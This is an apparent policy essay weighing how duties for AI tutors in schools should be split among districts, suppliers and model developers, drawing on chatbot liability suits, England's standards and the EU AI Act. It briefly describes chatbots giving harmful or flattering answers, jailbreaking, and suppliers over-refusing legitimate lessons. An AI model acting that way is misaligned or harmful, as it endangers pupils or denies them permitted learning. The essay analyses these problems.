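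The gap is widest in the staff time needed for detection. According to CoSN, 64% of districts with 25,000 to 149,999 pupils have at least 50 IT staff, while 78% of those with fewer than 1,750 have between one and three. In her testimony, Mote cited a finding that districts used an average of 2,982 digital tools over a school year. At two hours per tool, checking them all would take nearly 6,000 hours, or about three people working full time for a year. A small district probably uses fewer tools, and many of them contain no AI, but its one technician also has other IT work to do.

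A gatekeeper duty would therefore add least in the districts best able to meet it. Cost is another difficulty. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017), which concerns corporate fraud, argues that gatekeeper liability is justified only if, combined with direct liability, it deters wrongdoing more cheaply than the alternatives. The United States has about 13,000 school districts, and having each one test the same tutor looks more expensive than having the supplier test it once.

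### Too little capacity and too much blame

Few people dispute that small institutions lack expertise. The Federation of American Scientists' *Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails for Student Safety* (2026) argues that many districts cannot evaluate suppliers' claims or negotiate protective contracts. Alix Gallagher of Policy Analysis for California Education, a research center at Stanford, said it was "close to impossible for districts and schools to keep up" as companies add AI to products that schools already use. Even among the technology leaders who answered CoSN's survey, only slightly more than half said their districts require suppliers to provide safety information.

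The other objection is about blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people can blame a human operator for the failure of an automated system that the operator had limited control over. The operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. One of Elish's cases is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, in which ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the plane. The pilots got much of the blame, although years of automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

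An AI tutor could put a teacher in the same position. Suppose the supplier moves the invented district's tutor to a new model, which then responds badly to a distressed 13-year-old late one evening. The parents will probably call the school first and ask why the teacher set homework in the tutor and didn't read the chat. The teacher had no say in the model and may not have known that it had changed. Making the school the main gatekeeper in law would make it more likely that the teacher is blamed, and would give the supplier a ready defense.

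### Scaling and sharing the duty

Supporters of local control can reply that duties can vary between institutions and exclude things an institution cannot change. The hypothetical district could be responsible for deciding who uses the tutor and for how many hours, who receives its alerts and when to switch it off, but not for the model's wording. A large district might also have to test a tool with adults before pupils use it, while a three-school district might only have to choose from a list that somebody competent has checked.

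Small districts can do more than their staffing levels suggest. Hancock Place in St. Louis, with nearly 1,300 children, has a board-approved AI policy, a written plan for using AI and a set of vetted tools, according to Good Morning America. Districts can also share the work. The Montana School Boards Association released standard policy language in fall 2025, and the Missoula, Florence and Stevensville districts were considering how much of it to adopt, according to GovTech's *Montana School Boards Gradually Adopt AI Guidelines* (2026). A shared questionnaire called the K-12CVAT lets a supplier answer one set of risk questions for many districts, and Ohio is building a statewide repository of information on the privacy and effectiveness of classroom tools.

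Sharing the work is effective for policies and for the first check on a product, but it can't replace a person who reads an alert and knows that the pupil's father has just moved out. A consortium knows no more about a particular child than the supplier does, so it lacks the advantage that made the school a good candidate for gatekeeper. And if small districts may choose only from a state's list, the state decides which tools to admit and the districts only supervise their use.

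## The case for putting the main duty on developers and suppliers

Thousands of school districts could each test the same AI tutor, but none could fix the faults they found. A district that catches the tutor giving bad dieting advice can report it, block the tutor or put up with it. The supplier can rewrite the system prompt or tighten the filter the same day. If the fault comes from the model's training, the developer usually has to fix it. Either fix then reaches every school that uses the tutor, including those in small districts that never noticed the problem.

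Suppliers are also more likely to notice rare faults. Suppose an AI tutor gives a distressed pupil a dangerous answer once in every two million conversations. If each pupil in the invented district of 20,000 has two conversations a week for 36 weeks, the district would have about 1.4 million conversations a year and, on average, less than one such answer. A district of 1,200 pupils would average one about every 23 years. A supplier serving a hundred districts of 20,000 pupils would have about 72 cases a year to learn from.

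The supplier has to search its logs for dangerous answers, because some set off no filter and prompt no complaint. Under zero-retention terms like MagicSchool's, the developer has no logs to search, so the privacy terms that schools want leave most of this work to the supplier.

### Updates after approval

A district that approves an AI tutor in August has approved a particular model and system prompt. The supplier may change either by November, sometimes because the developer is retiring the old model, and pupils then use a product that nobody in the district has tested.

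A model update can improve most answers and make a few worse. The new model might be better at algebra but quicker to agree with a 13-year-old who says she is skipping meals. District staff would see the same logo and dashboard. To find the problem, they would have to know the model had changed and then repeat the August trial. The supplier always knows about the change, and it can usually test the new model before any child uses it. A district could try to require a fixed version in its contract, but that would work only while the developer kept the old model running.

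### The English supply-chain rule

England's Department for Education makes companies responsible for testing updates to their AI products for schools. Its standards, first published in January 2025 and expanded a year later, call for "sufficient testing" of new versions or models before release. Where a company further up the supply chain has to meet a standard, the supplier that deals with the school still has "responsibility for assuring" that it does.

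Suppose a school in Leeds buys a tutor from a small company that runs it on an American developer's model. The department expects the tutor to resist jailbreaking, which means users' attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules. Its resistance depends partly on how the developer trained the model. The supplier must assure the school that the whole product meets the standard, so the school doesn't have to approach the developer. If the model is too easy to jailbreak, the supplier can add its own safety layer, switch to another developer or withdraw the tutor.

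Under the AI companies' usage policies, the supplier answers to the developer. Anthropic can ask a supplier for more safeguards, but the school has no part in that exchange. Under the English rule, the supplier answers to the school for both its own work and the developer's. The school also has much less to do than if it had to vet the model itself. It still chooses and supervises the tutor, but the department says the school should receive filtering that works as "a complete solution", without having to add its own.

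Under OpenAI's services agreement, the supplier is already solely responsible for judging whether the model's answers suit its purpose, and the English rule requires it to vouch for the model to schools. A tutoring company with ten staff can test a model's answers and read what the developer publishes. But it can't inspect the training, and the developer can decline to promise anything more, so the school may be relying on a small company's assurances about a large company's model.

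The standards are also only guidance. The department doesn't say how much testing is sufficient or what form the assurance should take. A supplier that adds features should review the product's stated purpose and indicate any change in its uses, but switching to a new model might not change the purpose or the uses. The department points suppliers to the General Product Safety Regulations 2005, which require products to be safe in normal or reasonably foreseeable use. It is foreseeable that a pupil will tell an AI maths tutor about self-harm, but it is less clear whether the regulations cover software that a school licenses.

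### Product liability and chatbots

Product liability law makes companies pay for injuries their defective products cause. In its strict form, the injured person doesn't have to prove that the company was careless, only that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. The defect can be in how the product was made, how it was designed, or what the company failed to warn about. Courts developed these rules for products such as cars and water heaters, so chatbot companies often begin by arguing that a chatbot isn't a product.

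In 2024, Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, along with the company's two founders and Google. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide after months of conversations with chatbots based on *Game of Thrones* characters. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025), Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed. A judge at that stage assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Conway decided only whether the law would support the claims if they were.

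Conway noted that courts generally don't treat ideas or words as products, so Garcia could not use product liability against what the characters expressed, but she could use it against the way the company had built the app. She cited the failure to confirm users' ages, the lack of any way to exclude indecent content, and characters programmed with human mannerisms. Families in earlier lawsuits against social media companies had also listed default settings and missing parental controls as design defects, according to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026).

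In an AI tutor, a dangerous sentence would count as words, while a missing alert to school staff, a badly built age band or a default that leaves the tutor running at midnight would count as design. This law can therefore apply to much of what schools want from suppliers.

The ruling on negligence, which requires carelessness, also matters for schools. In Florida, a person ordinarily has no duty to prevent someone else's suicide unless they have taken that person into custody, as a hospital does with a patient. Character.AI never had custody of Sewell, but Conway held that Garcia had sufficiently alleged a duty because the defendants had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and were in a position to control that risk.

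Garcia sued Google partly as the alleged maker of a component. Under Florida law a component maker is liable if its component was defective and caused the harm, or if it substantially participated in building the component into a product and that work made the product defective. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology and tailored computing services, and Conway found those allegations enough. A developer that sells a tutoring company the same access it sells everyone would look much less involved. A family suing that developer would probably have to show that the model itself was defective.

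No court decided whether Character.AI's app was defective or had caused Sewell's death. In January 2026, the companies agreed in principle to settle several families' cases, and the filings contained no admission of liability (Fortune, 2026). The parties settled Garcia's case and the court dismissed it in October (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*).

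The open questions now concern OpenAI. Eight state attorneys general sued it on October 14, mainly alleging that it falsely claimed its products were safe, and many of the private suits are now in a single California proceeding (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). One of the newest suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. When KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* on December 1, the families were still waiting to learn whether the law could hold a developer responsible. The EU addresses liability more directly in its new Product Liability Directive, which member states were due to put into national law by December 9, 2026. The directive names software as a product and covers defects that a maker introduces through updates.

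A court award is also worth only what the company can pay. Google agreed to a $2.7 billion licensing deal with Character.AI in 2024. By mid-October 2026 Character.AI was in bankruptcy, and the opening bid for the assets Disney hadn't sought was $10 million in cash plus taking on some of the company's liabilities. Many school suppliers are far smaller than Character.AI was at its height. If the duty stopped at the supplier, an injured child's family could be left with nothing, which is a good reason to allow some claims against the developer.

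### When the school hands over the product

Sewell downloaded Character.AI himself. If a school had given it to him, the company could have blamed the school for choosing the app or ignoring a warning. In Florida, a jury can assign part of the fault to someone the family cannot sue, and the company then pays only its own share. Since state law often shields public schools from lawsuits, a family could collect none of the school's share.

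The company would probably still owe a duty to the child if a school handed out its AI tutor. Conway based that duty on control of the risk, and the school would not control how the company built the tutor. But a school has something close to custody of its pupils during the day, so on Conway's reasoning the school and the company could both owe the child a duty.

A duty to warn parents is harder to apply when the school provides the product. Garcia alleged that she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known its dangers. But a parent whose child gets an AI tutor from school may never see a warning, because the supplier dealt only with the district. The supplier would argue that warning the district was enough.

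### Whether a school can play the doctor's part

Drug makers already have a defense of that kind. They can usually meet their duty to warn about a prescription drug by warning the doctor, whom lawyers call a "learned intermediary". The law firm Winston & Strawn explains in *A New Intermediary* (2025) that the doctrine assumes doctors have the specialized knowledge to weigh a drug's risks, deal directly with patients, and are in the best position to advise them. Every US state has adopted it in some form, according to Reed Smith, another law firm. If it covered schools, a supplier could send the district a list of the tutor's known risks and would not have to warn parents itself.

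The nearest precedent is *Mazur v. Merck & Co* (Scirica, 1992), a federal appeals court decision about a vaccination drive in Philadelphia schools. In February 1982, pupils at the Morrison School received Merck's measles vaccine in the gym. A school nurse checked their forms against their health records and looked for signs of illness, but no doctor was present. Lisa Mazur received the vaccine although her mother had refused consent. The next year doctors diagnosed her with a fatal neurological disease, and the family sued Merck for failing to warn them.

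The court held that the nurse was not a learned intermediary, a role that requires an individual medical judgment based on "knowledge of both patient and palliative" (remedy). The nurse couldn't prescribe drugs and hadn't known that the disease was a possible complication of the vaccine.

A teacher may know a pupil far better than the nurse knew Lisa Mazur, but she knows less about an AI tutor than the nurse knew about the vaccine. Merck's leaflet gave a rate of about one case of the disease per million doses. A teacher would need a comparable figure for the tutor's dangerous answers to weigh its risks, and she can't even read its system prompt. Schools also tend to give tutors to whole classes, much as the pupils were vaccinated as a group in the gym. Schools come closest to a doctor's judgment about an individual patient when a special education team meets a parent to decide whether one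 child should use a particular tool, but that team still has no way to know how the model behaves.

The court held that when nobody weighs the risks for each patient, the maker must warn families itself or oblige the buyer to do so. Merck still won. Its contract required the federal Centers for Disease Control (CDC), which bought the vaccine, to provide for either a doctor's judgment or warnings that parents could understand. The court thought it reasonable for Merck to rely on the CDC, given the agency's expertise and Merck's research into the agency and continued checks on its work. Merck also had to tell the CDC about any risks it discovered after the sale.

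On that reasoning, a supplier could oblige a district to warn parents about the supplier's tutor, but only if it could reasonably expect the district to do it well. A district with lawyers and a large technical staff might qualify, but one with a single technician probably wouldn't. Lisa's mother said that even the CDC's notice never reached her. A model update that brought new risks would require a new notice. The court in *Mazur* was predicting how Pennsylvania's courts would treat vaccines, so another court could decline to extend the decision to software. The doctrine covers only warnings, so even if a school qualified, the supplier could still face a claim that the tutor's design was defective.

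### Unfamiliar classrooms, blocked lessons and excluded minors

A company can owe a duty about foreseeable risks without knowing each child, as Merck did without having heard of Lisa Mazur. Critics of a company duty point out that a developer can't know that a class has just lost a classmate, or that one pupil reads at the level of a much younger child. The English standards expect filters to adjust to a pupil's age and needs, including special educational needs. The supplier has to build that adjustment and choose safe default settings, while the school has to supply the facts about its pupils. If the school enters the wrong ages, it is responsible for that failure.

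Strict defaults can also block legitimate lessons. A class studying contraception needs a tutor that will discuss sex, and a class reading *Romeo and Juliet* needs one that will discuss suicide. A company penalised for harmful answers but not for wrongly refusing questions has an incentive to refuse. One remedy is to let a teacher open a topic for a particular lesson and record why, as the Department for Education already allows for time limits. This works for planned lessons but does little for a pupil who has a private question about puberty in the evening and nobody at home to ask. Suppliers would need to test for wrongly refused questions as well as harmful answers, and buyers would need to ask for both results.

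Companies might also respond to a heavier duty by shutting minors out. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would end chat for under-18s, as LexisNexis reported. Many parents would welcome that from a companion app. A company that sells AI tutors to schools can't exclude children without closing its business, but a model developer can refuse to serve that company, and Google's ordinary API terms already rule out services for minors. However, Google opened its own chatbot to school pupils of every age after Garcia had sued it, so the threat of liability has not kept every large developer out of schools.

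A stronger worry is that careful developers might leave the market first. Suppliers could then turn to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The developer of such a model can't monitor, repair or withdraw other companies' copies, so the supplier has nearly all the control but may not have the skill to retrain a model safely. Under the English rule, the supplier would still have to assure schools that its tutor met every standard, but nobody outside the company would have checked that claim.

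## The case for outside approval or a pause

Under England's product standards, a school relies on its supplier's assurance that an AI tutor is safe. Many parents, teachers' unions and campaigners trust neither schools nor suppliers to judge safety, and want outside approval, a pause, or both. The Massachusetts Teachers Association's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and EdTech Campaign Toolkit* (2026) includes draft school board resolutions for members to use, covering a moratorium, an approval policy, and the two combined.

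### Providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 is the most detailed law on how a company and a school should share responsibility for an AI tool. The "provider" is the company that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. For an AI tutor, the provider is usually the supplier, and the school is the "deployer". Developers of general-purpose models have separate and lighter duties, such as giving suppliers documentation about the model.

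The heavy duties apply only to uses that the Act lists as high-risk. Education has four:

- deciding who gets into a school or which school they go to
- evaluating learning outcomes, including when the results steer what a pupil learns next
- assessing what level of education someone should receive
- watching for prohibited behavior during tests

The high-risk list covers tools with power over a child's education, so it probably includes a tutor that scores answers and uses the scores to choose the next lesson. It may not include a chatbot that only explains photosynthesis, even if a pupil tells the chatbot that she is skipping meals and its reply could harm her.

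The provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks for as long as it is in use and consider whether it could harm people under 18. The provider must also check the training data, document the system, build in logs and human oversight, and write instructions for the school. It then assesses the system against these requirements, signs a declaration, registers the system in an EU database, and reports serious incidents after the sale.

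The school must follow the system's instructions and have trained staff with the necessary authority oversee it. If the system seems dangerous, the school must stop using it and tell the provider and the national regulator. It must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and tell pupils when the system helps to make decisions about them. A public school must also assess the system's effect on people's fundamental rights before first using it.

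A school can itself become a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or uses an ordinary system for a new purpose that makes it high-risk. If a school in Lyon started marking its final exams with a general chatbot whose maker never intended it for marking, the school could owe all the provider's duties for software it can't inspect. The chatbot's maker would normally have to help with information and technical access, but not if it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses, which most makers have good reason to do.

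Under the Act, providers of high-risk education systems assess their own products, and no independent body has to review a tutor before it is sold to schools. Regulators can investigate later and order a product off the market. The Act requires independent assessors mainly for some biometric systems and for products that already needed them, such as many medical devices.

Most of these duties don't apply yet, either. The Act's ban on inferring emotions in schools and workplaces, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons, has applied since February 2025. The high-risk duties were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but that year EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for education and the other listed uses.

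### England and the American states

England could go further than the EU. In April 2026 a member of Parliament asked about AI features in products such as Google's school software. In a reply recorded in the Department for Education's *Primary Education* (2026), the minister Olivia Bailey said the department "is considering consulting on a certification scheme" for generative AI in education. Before it could introduce a scheme, the department would have to decide to consult and then hold the consultation. It would also have to decide who does the testing, who pays, and whether schools could still buy uncertified products.

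American states mostly vet school software for privacy. Under New York's Education Law 2-d, a supplier must sign an agreement on how it handles pupils' data, explain what it collects, and meet security standards. New York City checks these requirements in its own review, but according to New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*, the review currently covers only privacy and security. The city plans to add bias, equity and teaching effectiveness. Until it does, an AI tutor that protects pupils' data but gives them terrible advice about dieting could pass.

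The *2026 AI Guardrails Model Policy* (2026) from ExcelinEd, an education policy group founded by Jeb Bush, would have a state education department write an evaluation framework and publish a list of the tools it had reviewed. The framework would have to cover privacy, accessibility and fit with teaching. It would not have to cover what a tool says to a distressed child, although the policy separately requires suppliers to keep answers age-appropriate.

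One version of the policy left the section on whether tools work blank. ExcelinEd's *Preparing Our Schools* describes an update that fills it by requiring suppliers to meet federal evidence standards or accept contracts that pay according to pupils' results. Newer tools could go through state-run trials that parents could opt out of. The federal standards have four levels, and the lowest requires only a research-based rationale and a continuing effort to study the effects, so a state that accepted it could approve a product before any study had shown that it works.

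States have also paid little attention to age. The Manhattan Institute's *One Size Does Not Fit All* found that no state had organized its AI guidance around what suits children at each stage of development. The guidance mostly covers how schools should use AI, not whether a six-year-old should use it at all.

### When an approved product changes

Critics of certification point out that a certificate describes the product as it was on the day of the test. ExcelinEd's model would require a state to update its criteria only every two years. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 14 months after releasing it, so an AI model could be released and retired between updates.

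Changes made to an AI system after approval are a serious problem for a one-time certificate, but regulators have ways to handle them. Under the EU AI Act, a provider that substantially modifies a high-risk system must assess it again, though the provider is the first to judge whether swapping the model counts. The US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of AI medical software submit a plan listing the changes they expect to make and the tests each must pass. Changes within the plan don't need a new application.

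A certifier could do the same for AI tutors. It might write several hundred test conversations in which a child mentions self-harm, abuse or not eating, and require each new model to pass the test before any pupil uses it. It would have to keep some of them secret, or suppliers would tune their tutors to the test. It would also need permanent technical staff, which is more than a published list requires. The Federation of American Scientists recommends that states set up technical assistance and supplier accountability programs, and encourage districts to keep checking tools after they buy them.

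Independent reviews already exist, but they have no legal force. Klein reported that Common Sense Media, a children's media group, rated Google's AI search features "unacceptable" for children. The rating did not require Google or any school to act.

### The call for a five-year pause

Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, published a statement on April 16, 2026 calling for a five-year pause on all generative AI products that pupils use, from preschool through high school. According to Fairplay's *Pause GenAI in PreK-12 Schools for 5 Years, Orgs and Experts Say* (2026), 120 organizations and 142 experts from the US and Canada signed it. The signatories want governments to use that time to commission independent audits, register the products already in schools, and set up a vetting process for new ones. Leonie Haimson, who co-chairs the Parent Coalition for Student Privacy, told Fortune (2026)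 that schools had taken more than ten years to ban phones and "can't afford that again".

Fairplay's *Coalition of Organizations and Experts Calls for Pause on Generative AI* (2026) argues for a pause because its signatories think AI products weaken children's thinking by doing the work for them, replace human relationships, expose children to harmful or false answers, and collect their data. The signatories add that nobody has settled who is responsible for the harm.

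Some of the evidence is weaker than the statement suggests. According to the statement, pupils who study with chatbots do worse on tests than pupils without them, even when the chatbot is set up not to give answers. One of its two sources for this is a news article about an experiment with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. Students who had practiced with ordinary ChatGPT did 17% worse on a later exam than students who had practiced without it, but those who had used a version designed to give hints did about as well as the students without AI. The experiment is a good argument against giving pupils a plain chatbot, but it didn't find that a carefully designed tutor harms exam results.

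The conditions for ending the pause are also so demanding that, taken literally, they could never be met. Products would have to demonstrate "absolute safety", which no textbook, playground or teacher could do. There would also have to be no cheating with them, which depends on pupils as much as on products. A more useful test would be whether a tool is safer and better for a child than what the child would otherwise be doing.

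Fairplay has also written a policy that a district can adopt, the *Model Moratorium on Generative AI Products in School* (2026). It is more practical than the statement because it ends after five years unless the district renews it.

### The moratoriums in New York City and Los Angeles

The two largest US districts announced their own pauses on the same day, September 2, 2026. The table compares them with Fairplay's model.

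| | New York City | Los Angeles | Fairplay's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 2026–27 school year | 2026–27 school year | Five years |
| Pupils | Age two to eighth grade, nearly 600,000 | All grades, an estimated 378,000 | All pupils in the district |
| What stops | Software with generative AI that pupils use; companion chatbots in every grade | Any site or app that the web filter classes as an AI tool, on district devices and accounts | Buying, piloting and renewing generative AI products for pupils |
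| Exceptions | Technology in a pupil's disability plan; necessary tools for pupils with disabilities or learning English; supervised career courses and pilots in high schools | Federal disability law still requires technology in a pupil's plan | Legally required accommodations; cases where a curriculum goal is impossible without AI |
| Staff | May plan lessons with AI but not grade | The block is on pupils | May use AI if the tool processes no pupil data |
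| Next step | Advisory group reports in April 2027 | Committee makes recommendations by the end of the school year | Expires unless renewed |

Explaining New York's reasons, Mayor Zohran Mamdani said he had yet to see a study showing that AI benefits elementary or middle school pupils, apart from research the companies had paid for. He and the schools chancellor, Kamar Samuels, also argued that children learn by struggling with hard problems among other people (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels*, transcript, 2026).

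The city dropped more than 38 programs or turned off their AI features. The reading tutor Amira and products from the publisher HMH had to run without AI. If a supplier can't separate the AI from the rest of the product, schools lose the whole product. Victor Lee, a Stanford education professor, told Klein to expect odd borderline cases because some translation and graphics tools now contain generative AI.

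High schools got limited access instead of a ban. The NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026) describes pilots of five tools for at most 50,000 pupils, in no more than five classes per school and under a trained teacher's supervision. Pupils use Quill, a reading and writing tool, for no more than 15 minutes a week.

Los Angeles gave less explanation. Its officials told K-12 Dive that the restrictions would last while the district reviewed how pupils use AI and what safeguards they need. Before the restrictions, pupils aged 13 and over could use approved tools after a lesson on digital citizenship. The web filter that now blocks AI also applies when a pupil signs in to a district account on a personal device, according to *LAUSD students barred from AI use* (Dale, 2026).

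New York and Los Angeles imposed their AI moratoriums themselves, using the power to refuse that every school has, and next year's officials can reverse them. Mills Rodrigo (2026) recounts in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* that Los Angeles blocked ChatGPT in December 2022 and New York did so in January 2023. By May 2023 New York's chancellor was ready to embrace it, and by August Los Angeles was considering looser rules. A state could make a pause harder to reverse. In *Why California teachers want a statewide pause on AI in classrooms*, a CalMatters commentary published on December 2, 2026, teachers ask for a pause until staff have had training and California has stronger privacy protections.

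Campaigners had asked New York City for a two-year pause. Fairplay's *Statement on NYC Public Schools AI Policy* (2026) called the city's policy a step in the right direction but said it was too short and had too many exceptions. Mayor Mamdani replied that the city would extend or amend the policy after seeing the results.

One year will probably not produce the results he needs. The advisory group reports about seven months after the start of term. All five pilots are in high schools, so the city will learn how younger pupils manage without AI but nothing new about how AI affects them. Even in the pilots, 15 minutes a week adds up to about nine hours over a 36-week school year, which is very little time to detect an effect on learning. The city says it is still developing "a limited evaluation plan".

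### What a product would have to prove

The Parabola Center, a legal policy group, has proposed a way to decide which products may return. Its director, Shaleen Title, was one of the five people who wrote the April statement. The center's *Student-First AI Policy* is a model for local districts, which the center describes as the long-term next step. Any AI product for pupils would first have to meet evidence-based standards for safety, privacy and educational effectiveness. The center complains that companies say their tools are effective and have guardrails but often fail to support this with independent data.

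Suppliers could meet the privacy test soonest. All five of New York's pilot tools have passed the city's privacy and security review. The safety test is harder to meet because a supplier's own results would not be independent, and an outside tester would need access to the tutor before and after each model change.

Suppliers probably can't prove efficacy yet. The recent review that Stanford cites found no high-quality causal study of a pupil-facing AI tool in US schools. A supplier could pay an independent team to run one, but might replace the model before a trial lasting a school year was finished. If applied strictly, the policy would therefore be an indefinite pause. It would also need an exemption for research, because researchers can't measure an AI tutor's effects if pupils aren't allowed to use it.

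The policy also returns the final decision to the district, and a small district would need a state or a group of districts to judge whether a trial was sound.

### Pupils who use AI at home

A school moratorium does not cover personal devices. Los Angeles officials said they had no mechanism or policy to stop pupils using AI on their own devices for schoolwork, and under Fairplay's model, the school handbook governs unapproved use. When a reporter in New York raised cheating at home, Samuels said that the policy limits AI in school and that the city would keep supporting teachers and talking with parents.

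This objection matters most for the gravest harms. No ban on school software would have kept Sewell Setzer III off Character.AI. Cheating is also hard to prevent with such a ban, because pupils can use chatbots on their phones. In a Pew survey that the April statement cites, 60% of teenagers said pupils at their school used chatbots to cheat at least somewhat often.

Supporters can reply that a school is still responsible for the tools it requires pupils to use. That doesn't address Krueger's objection that a ban removes adult guidance. To address it, a pause would have to come with lessons about AI.

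### Gaps between pupils

Some critics fear that a pause will hurt poorer pupils most, because better-off families can pay for AI at home. Fairplay argues the opposite in its statement, saying that schools with less money get less safe versions of AI products and are more likely to rely on AI tutors, while pupils at richer schools have human teachers. The moratoriums are three months old, so there are no test results yet to show who is right. If the Turkish experiment is a guide, a pupil with an ordinary chatbot at home has no clear advantage in mathematics and may be worse off.

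The fear is better founded for pupils who can't take part in a lesson without software. USC Rossier (2026), from the University of Southern California's education school, counts access, language access, disability protections, privacy and fair decisions among pupils' civil rights. A ban could therefore protect some of those rights while violating others. New York and Fairplay both exempt technology in a pupil's formal disability plan. A child with undiagnosed dyslexia won't have one, and families with time and money are often better at getting one. New York also promises other necessary tools to pupils with disabilities and those learning English, which should help if teachers know about it.

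Children's knowledge of AI may also become unequal. A child whose parents use AI at work can learn at home what it gets wrong, while other children depend more on school. New York's high school pupils will get two 45-minute lessons a year. Hidalgo (2026), in *NYC's DOE AI Ban*, notes that the city announced none for the younger pupils, who are the ones under the ban.

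## Which settings an institution can control, and whether they work

A school that allows an AI tutor still has to set it up. Whether a careful administrator can make the tutor safer for a particular group of children depends on which settings the supplier built and what they change, though people who want schools to carry the main duty tend to assume it's possible.

### Gemini for Education

Gemini for Education is the version of Google's chatbot that comes with a school's Google accounts. An administrator can turn it on or off for everyone or for chosen groups, such as a single grade. According to Google's *Turn the Gemini App on or off*, a change can take up to 24 hours, so schools can't rely on this setting to cut off access quickly in an emergency.

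Google sorts school accounts into two age bands, under 18 and 18 or over. Elementary and secondary school accounts are all in the younger band unless an administrator moves them, which is a sensible default. Google applies stricter content rules to that band, according to its *Quickstart Guide to Gemini for Education and Gemini Notebook for Admins* (2026). It also shows pupils a short introduction to using AI responsibly, and checks an answer against Google Search the first time a pupil asks a factual question. Schools can't turn on some features for pupils. For example, pupils can create images but can't edit them.

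Six-year-olds and 17-year-olds are in the same age band, so a district that thinks first-graders need simpler and more cautious answers than high school juniors has no age setting for that. It can only turn Gemini off for the first-graders.

The school controls how long Google saves pupils' chats. History is on by default and lasts 18 months. An administrator can change that to three or 36 months or turn history off, and pupils can't override the choice. Administrators can also search and export the chats with Vault, Google's record-keeping tool. But if a school turns history off for privacy, Google may keep a chat for no more than 72 hours, so the school would probably have nothing to search if a parent complained a week later. Turning history off also disconnects Gemini from the pupil's other Google apps, which some schools might consider a benefit.

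Google's instructions for administrators describe no daily time limit and no way for a school to write its own system prompt. Google does cap pupils' use of its stronger models to manage demand, with one limited to 25 prompts every four hours. Google tells users they can continue the same chat with a faster model after reaching the cap, so these caps would not end a pupil's late-night conversation.

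Companies can also add features to a tool that a school has already approved. In September 2025 Google let pupils under 18 make quizzes with Canvas, a workspace inside Gemini, and *Quizzes in the Gemini app are now available to under-18 users* (2025) states that administrators had no separate control for Canvas. When a school turns on the Gemini app for its 16-year-olds, it also opens the Gemini tab in Google Classroom, the software where teachers set assignments, because that feature is on by default for all ages (Google, *Manage access to Gemini in Classroom*). An administrator who wants only the app has to turn off the Classroom feature separately.

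### Copilot Chat, ChatGPT and Khanmigo

Microsoft's Copilot Chat also has switches for groups of users, in addition to the age labels that keep out children under 13. It answers from the web and from files that pupils upload, and it can't read the school's emails or documents. Schools can decide which custom agents pupils may use, a control that Google's instructions don't describe. These agents are versions of Copilot with their own instructions, so a school could offer a history agent that asks questions before it explains anything. But the setup guide by jseghersMSFT describes no way to make pupils use such an agent instead of ordinary chat, and it doesn't mention time limits.

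Microsoft's controls can confuse even the people who run them. An administrator commented under that guide that his school had already blocked Copilot for pupils by other means and had never filled in the age labels, and he asked whether the block would still hold. In a later notice, republished by itelio, Microsoft warned organizations that an update would by default restore Copilot Chat for some mobile users whom existing controls had blocked. Microsoft wrote the notice for organizations in general, and few schools may have relied on those controls, but any that did would have had to read it to know that pupils had regained access.

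OpenAI offers schools no settings for pupils because ChatGPT for Teachers has no pupil accounts. Pupils who use OpenAI's models in class through another company's AI tutor get whatever settings that company built.

Khanmigo is one such tutor. Khan Academy chooses its models and writes its instructions. Teachers can pause it for four hours, which is the closest any of these products comes to a time limit, but access returns automatically unless the teacher acts again.

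### What England expects of a tutor

The product standards from England's Department for Education require much more than these settings provide. The January 2026 update added sections on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health and manipulation, so the standards now cover how an AI tutor teaches and talks as well as what it blocks.

An AI tutor should begin with hints or partial steps, ask the pupil to try, and show a full solution only after a genuine attempt. If the product also has a mode that gives complete answers, a pupil should need a teacher's approval to switch to it, or at least meet some obstacle. Filters have to work throughout the conversation, catch misspellings, handle several languages, and work as well on a pupil's own phone as on a school laptop. When a pupil reaches a hard time limit, the session should end and stay closed until staff reset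 it.

The rules on personality are the strictest. The Department for Education expects products to avoid names and avatars that suggest a person, and even phrases like "I think". It makes an exception for short role-play for teaching, such as practicing a conversation in French. AI tutors should not flatter pupils (the department's example is "That's a brilliant idea - you should do it!"), and they should retain only information that helps with learning or that monitoring requires.

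Most chatbots would break the "I think" rule within a few sentences. Gemini has a Guided Learning feature, but Google's instructions to administrators don't describe a way to make it the default, so a school can't meet the rule about hints by changing a setting.

The table sorts the main expectations by who can meet them.

| What the department expects | Who can deliver it | What is left for the school |
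|---|---|---|
| Different permissions for different users | Supplier builds the switches | Sets them |
| Filtering that suits a pupil's age and needs | Supplier, with help from the developer's training | Enters ages and needs correctly |
| Filtering that lasts through a long conversation | Developer trains the model; supplier adds a filter | Reports failures |
| Hints before answers | Supplier, through the system prompt | Picks a mode, if the product has one |
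| Time limits that pupils can't bypass | Supplier | Resets or overrides them |
| No human-like persona | Supplier picks the name and avatar; developer shapes how the model talks | Nothing |
| No flattery | Mostly the developer; supplier can instruct the model against it | Nothing |
| Testing new versions | Supplier, before release | Repeats its own trial, if it hears of the change |

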